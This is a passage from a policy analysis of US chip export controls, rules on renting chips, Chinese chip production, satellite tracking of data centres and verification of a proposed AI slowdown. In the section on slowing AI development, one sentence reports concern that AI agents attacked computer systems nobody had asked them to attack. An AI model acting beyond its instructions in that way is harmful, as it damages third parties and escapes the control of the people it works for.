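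Smaller laboratories have fewer resources to fall back on. They lose money and need new models to attract investors. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the release could slip into 2027. The gap between Moonshot's major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it loses all overseas computing power, a person familiar with the company told Reuters.

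The rule is not the only cause of these delays, and GLM-5.5 was due in the same month the rule took effect. American labs have also been blocking Chinese distillation of their models. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA he expects this to hurt sooner than the loss of rented chips, because it affects the later stages of training, while losing rented chips affects the long initial runs that produce a new flagship (Lin, *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*).

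Paul Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than others on overseas Nvidia chips, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. DeepSeek may therefore be better protected than Alibaba against losing access to rented chips, even though it is much smaller.

Estimates of the total effect depend on enforcement. In ChinaTalk's model, every ten percentage points of rented computing power that the rule stops would set back China's supply for frontier training by a little over a month by the end of 2028. ChinaTalk's estimate of six months therefore implies that the rule stops somewhat more than half of the rentals. Rhodium Group estimated that strict enforcement against both smuggling and renting, along with an end to H200 licences, would make the American lead in computing power 12-fold rather than 6-fold in 2027, because Chinese companies would have about half as much as they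 otherwise would.

### Likely gaps in the rule

The largest gap may be an exemption for recommendation systems, which choose the videos or products that an app shows its users. Data centres need no licence for computing power that Chinese companies use only for this purpose, though they must file a notice with BIS. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance does need recommendation systems, but the same chips can also train language models, so BIS would have to find out how they were being used.

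The rule also does not currently cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. Middlemen in countries the rule does not single out, such as Japan or Kazakhstan, might also lease computing power to Chinese customers. The remote-access limit applies there too, but BIS would have to find out who the real customer was, which took years in the case of Megaspeed.

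The rule also has a legal weakness. BIS used to tell companies that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over such services, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now says its October 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals. A data-centre operator that took BIS to court could cite the agency's earlier advice.

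Even without a court case, officials have a lot of discretion, because BIS will review licence applications case by case and has not said what it will consider. Operators that were already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

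## What a Chinese chip supply would mean for export controls and compute governance

The November 2026 rule on renting applies to data centres in Malaysia because they run on American-designed chips, and Washington can attach conditions to those wherever they go. It has no such control over a chip that Huawei designs, SMIC makes and a Chinese company installs in Inner Mongolia. As such chips multiply, American officials will have less say over who gets computing power, and outsiders will find it harder to tell how much China has. That uncertainty matters even to people who care little about which country leads, because many proposals for making AI safer depend on governments knowing where the chips are.

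### Four properties of computing power

Those proposals belong to compute governance, the attempt to steer AI development by tracking, allocating or restricting computing power. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the idea an influential early statement. It is hard to keep data, algorithms or finished models from anyone, because they are easy to copy. Computing power is easier to govern for four reasons:

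- Outsiders can detect it. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips in a building that uses a great deal of electricity.
- Suppliers can withhold it, because a chip is a physical object.
- Inspectors can count it, both in chips and in operations per second.
- Few firms supply it, particularly at the stages of design, EUV lithography and fabrication.

A government that uses these properties can learn who is building advanced AI and influence which systems they build and when. It can also cut off a company's supply as punishment for breaking the rules.

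Chinese production would do the most damage to Washington's power to withhold chips. Beijing would gain that power, because China's supply chain is also concentrated. SMIC makes most of China's advanced logic dies, CXMT makes most of its HBM, and Huawei sells more AI chips than any other Chinese firm. Beijing could use those three companies to hold back its own AI labs if it wanted to. It has already pressed SMIC to favour Huawei and kept most companies from importing the H200, though it did both to build up domestic industry, not to make AI safer.

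Washington could still withhold what China needs to make chips, such as machines, spare parts and memory. Withholding memory would make a large difference. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as China makes, its output would rise from about 1% of Nvidia's to about 11%.

A Chinese chip supply would also give other countries an alternative to American chips. Huawei has bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, and Washington scrambled to make a counteroffer, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. For now Huawei has too few chips to sell many abroad. Once it has some to spare, a US refusal to sell chips will matter much less to governments that can buy them from China.

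If China made all its own chips, they would be easier to count than if it smuggled and rented them, but harder to count than if it bought them openly from Nvidia, which publishes its sales. In ChinaTalk's April estimate, the top of the range for legally bought foreign chips was 1.4 times the bottom. The top was twice the bottom for Chinese-made chips, three times for rented chips, and nearly seven times for smuggled chips.

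### What satellites can see at Horinger

Large data centres remain visible no matter who makes their chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks a Huawei campus near Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia, from land clearing in October 2023. One building was running by June 2025, and two more by August 2026.

To judge whether a building was running, Epoch AI's analysts looked for spinning cooling fans, water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside. Spinning fan blades leave coloured streaks in satellite images because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. In March 2026 Building 4 had its cooling towers but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI did not count it as running until May.

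The analysts measured the cooling equipment to estimate how much heat it could remove, and therefore how much electricity the chips could use. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* puts the cooling capacity of the four AI buildings, three of them in use, at 286 megawatts. As a check, the site's substation can supply 304 megawatts and its backup generators 230, so the highest figure is about a third above the lowest. Epoch AI then used Huawei's sales, allowing for the time between sale and installation, to estimate that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these chips use 170 megawatts and have the computing power of 81,000 H100s, which is 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

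Satellite images give a much better estimate of a data center's electrical power than of its computing power. Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing per watt as China's, so the same 170 megawatts could support 81,000 H100 equivalents with Chinese chips or about 200,000 with Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 in early 2028, but part of that forecast relies on a report that the next building can hold 100,000 accelerators and a published figure for how full the area's racks are, neither of which satellites could confirm.

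Horinger was also easy to find because Huawei announced it and a local government published its building approvals. A secret site would not be announced, but its builders would struggle to hide it for long. Huawei's buildings at Horinger took about two years on average to go from bare shell to full operation, so anyone watching would have plenty of warning.

A small cluster could sit in an ordinary data centre without attracting attention. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100 equivalent, so a cluster at the 760-H100 threshold in the November rule would need about 1.6 megawatts, less than 1% of what Horinger uses. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* therefore proposes satellite images as one of several methods for checking future AI agreements.

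### The computing gap in 2027 and 2030

Rhodium Group's scenarios, whose 2030 figures appeared earlier, look different alongside the 2027 figures. They compare the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. "Deal-making" again means renting through the big American cloud companies. The percentages in brackets restate each lead as Chinese computing power divided by American.

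| American policy | 2027 | 2030, slow growth in Chinese chipmaking | 2030, fast growth in Chinese chipmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-making | 7 times (14%) | 5 times (20%) | 3 times (33%) |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times (8%) | 17 times (6%) | 5 times (20%) |

The outcome in 2027 depends on American policy. Even the deal-making lead of 7 times is slightly larger than the 6 times Rhodium Group expects without tighter enforcement, probably because both scenarios assume that Washington closes the unofficial routes. If those routes stayed open, Chinese firms would have little reason to rent through the approved one.

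By 2030, Chinese chip production matters as much as American policy. If American computing power is about the same in every scenario, Chinese firms gain 13 or 14 percentage points from fast growth in Chinese chipmaking, and the same from legal access to American clouds. Washington can end that access with a rule, but it can influence Chinese production only indirectly. Rhodium Group calls domestic expansion the dominant variable by 2030 under strict enforcement, which would leave Chinese firms few other sources of computing power.

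Fast growth would be hard to achieve. For the American lead to shrink from 12 times in 2027 to 5 times in 2030, the growth factor for Chinese computing power over those three years would have to be 2.4 times the American one. That looks at least as optimistic as Epoch AI's best case for Huawei in 2030. Problems with memory and yield make a lead nearer 17 times more likely, provided that the export controls on machines and memory hold.

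Rhodium Group expects Washington to stay somewhere between the two policies, because of fear of Chinese retaliation and the shifting influence of technology executives in the White House. It expects Beijing to keep building its own industry either way.

### Chips, machines or rented computing power

Controls on chips and on renting them take effect within months, while controls on chipmaking equipment mostly affect what China can make several years later. An administration worried about 2027 would therefore concentrate on enforcing the November rule, and one worried about 2030 would concentrate on equipment.

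Restricting cloud rentals would make it harder for Washington to monitor Chinese AI work, and Tan gave the ability to monitor it as a possible reason for leaving the route open. Cloud companies can technically monitor what their customers run, and American surveillance law lets the government collect intelligence on foreigners abroad from those companies. If Washington forces Chinese labs to use Huawei's chips in Inner Mongolia, it limits how much computing they can do but learns less about it.

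Selling China older chips has the opposite drawback. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s sold in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the sale would provide more computing power than ChinaTalk estimated China had in total in April, and 3.4 times what Huawei will make this year. It would undercut Huawei, but it would also double China's supply in one year.

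Tan thinks blocking remote access would make Washington's offers of older chips more valuable, since Chinese firms could no longer rent better ones. Those offers will still lose value as Huawei improves. A Chinese analyst told Global Times that Ascend and Cambricon chips can already do many of the jobs the H200 is best at, which are mostly running trained models. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has in any case stopped selling its licensed H200s to China.

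Congress wants to take some of these choices away from the administration. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the three bills attached to the defence package, would stop sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed that the best chips should go to American companies first. Senator Jim Banks reminded him that a year earlier Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against a bill that would have required this.

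### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026, is the bill with the most bearing on Chinese production. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that the bill would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China. It also names SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei, and would make licences for their fabs very hard to get, including those for spare parts and repairs. The same rules would automatically cover any new subsidiary. The Commerce Department would have 150 days to persuade the Netherlands and Japan to adopt equivalent controls. If it failed, it would have to impose them itself through the foreign direct product rule.

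Servicing is the most contested part. American toolmakers already can't service machines in China's advanced fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron can. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that both keep full-time staff at the fabs to calibrate machines and replace parts, and that some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without that staff.

ChinaTalk itself doubts this. Most of those engineers are Chinese employees or subcontractors, who could stay and do the same work for someone else at higher pay. Parts would be harder to replace, particularly the lasers that supply a DUV machine's light, though the Chinese firm RSLaser might be able to provide them. Losing foreign service would also push fabs towards Chinese etching and deposition tools, which are already good enough for advanced chips, unlike Chinese lithography machines. The slow decline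 in SMIC's output described earlier therefore still seems more likely than a sudden stop.

Foreign governments and toolmakers object to the bill. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). He wanted the bill taken out of the defence package and planned to ask other EU countries for support. Ten Dutch lawmakers called on the government to get the European Commission to publicly reject the bill's extraterritorial provisions.

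The toolmakers won one concession. Eastland reports that the version congressional leaders approved in December would require foreign firms to get American permission to service restricted machines, instead of banning them from doing so. The administration would be free to grant or refuse that permission, so the bill could change SMIC's prospects a great deal or hardly at all.

### Tracking where chips go

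The third bill, the Chip Security Act, would direct the Commerce Department to require that advanced chips sent abroad carry a means of location tracking or inventory. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But on 30 November Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show American auditors where Nvidia's processors are.

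One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds can be at most 200 km away, because the signal has to go there and back. The nearest part of mainland China is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. Because a smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, the test can prove that a chip is where its owner says it is, though it can't find a chip that never replies.

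Tracking would help most with diversion from Southeast Asia, where Megaspeed could not account for about 50,000 chips. It would do little about chips already smuggled, because their owners can keep them offline, and nothing about Huawei's chips unless Beijing ordered similar tracking.

### Slowing AI development, and checking that China does too

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and that democracies agree on common limits and then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Within days,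 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI expressed support.

The plan depends on China being behind. Amodei wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", and supports controls on chips and chipmaking equipment for that purpose. In November, he repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Washington should coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". His company has a commercial interest in weaker Chinese competitors, as Nvidia has in the Chinese market. But the argument holds regardless of these interests, because a company or country that slows down while a rival doesn't will eventually lose its lead, and with it much of its influence over how others build AI.

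How long the United States could afford to slow down depends on how the lead translates into time:

lead in years = ln(lead as a multiple) ÷ ln(yearly growth as a multiple)

If computing power tripled every year, a threefold lead in computing power would be worth one year, a sixfold lead about 1.6 years, and a twelvefold lead about 2.3 years. But the gap between models is much smaller. *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that the best Chinese models have been only about six months behind American ones for some time, helped by rented chips, distillation and efficient methods. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger from AI. An American slowdown that long would last longer than the six-month lead, so it would need either a wider lead or an agreement that China would slow down too.

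Trump rejected a proposed slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes an article in the Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet, that called the proposal an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. A Chinese leader who expected that outcome would have a strong reason to build more fabs and no reason to slow down.

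Any agreement would also need verification, and the method would depend on which chips Chinese labs used. If they ran mostly on Nvidia's chips, inspectors could rely partly on Nvidia's sales records and tracking software. If they ran on domestic chips, inspectors would have to count chips inside China's own supply chain. Packaging plants would probably be the best place to do this, since every AI chip passes through one to have its logic dies and memory joined. Inspectors could then look for the same serial numbers in declared data centres and use satellites to search for undeclared ones.

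The count of China's chips would have to be accurate, and more so as production grew. If it missed 5% of Huawei's 2026 output, the missing chips would equal 44,000 H100s, or about half a Horinger. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, 5% would be 600,000 to 900,000 H100 equivalents, or seven to eleven Horingers. Outside estimates of how many advanced wafers SMIC processes currently differ by more than a factor of two. Inspectors would also have to establish how many chips China owned when counting began. ChinaTalk's low and high estimates of China's total in April, including rented chips, were 3 million H100 equivalents apart.

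Beijing would be reluctant to let inspectors in while US export controls remain in place. Inspectors counting wafers at SMIC could also see which foreign machines and parts it relies on, and Washington would want that information to decide what to block next. If China replaced its foreign machines, it would have less to fear from inspectors, but also less need of anything Washington could offer in return for access.
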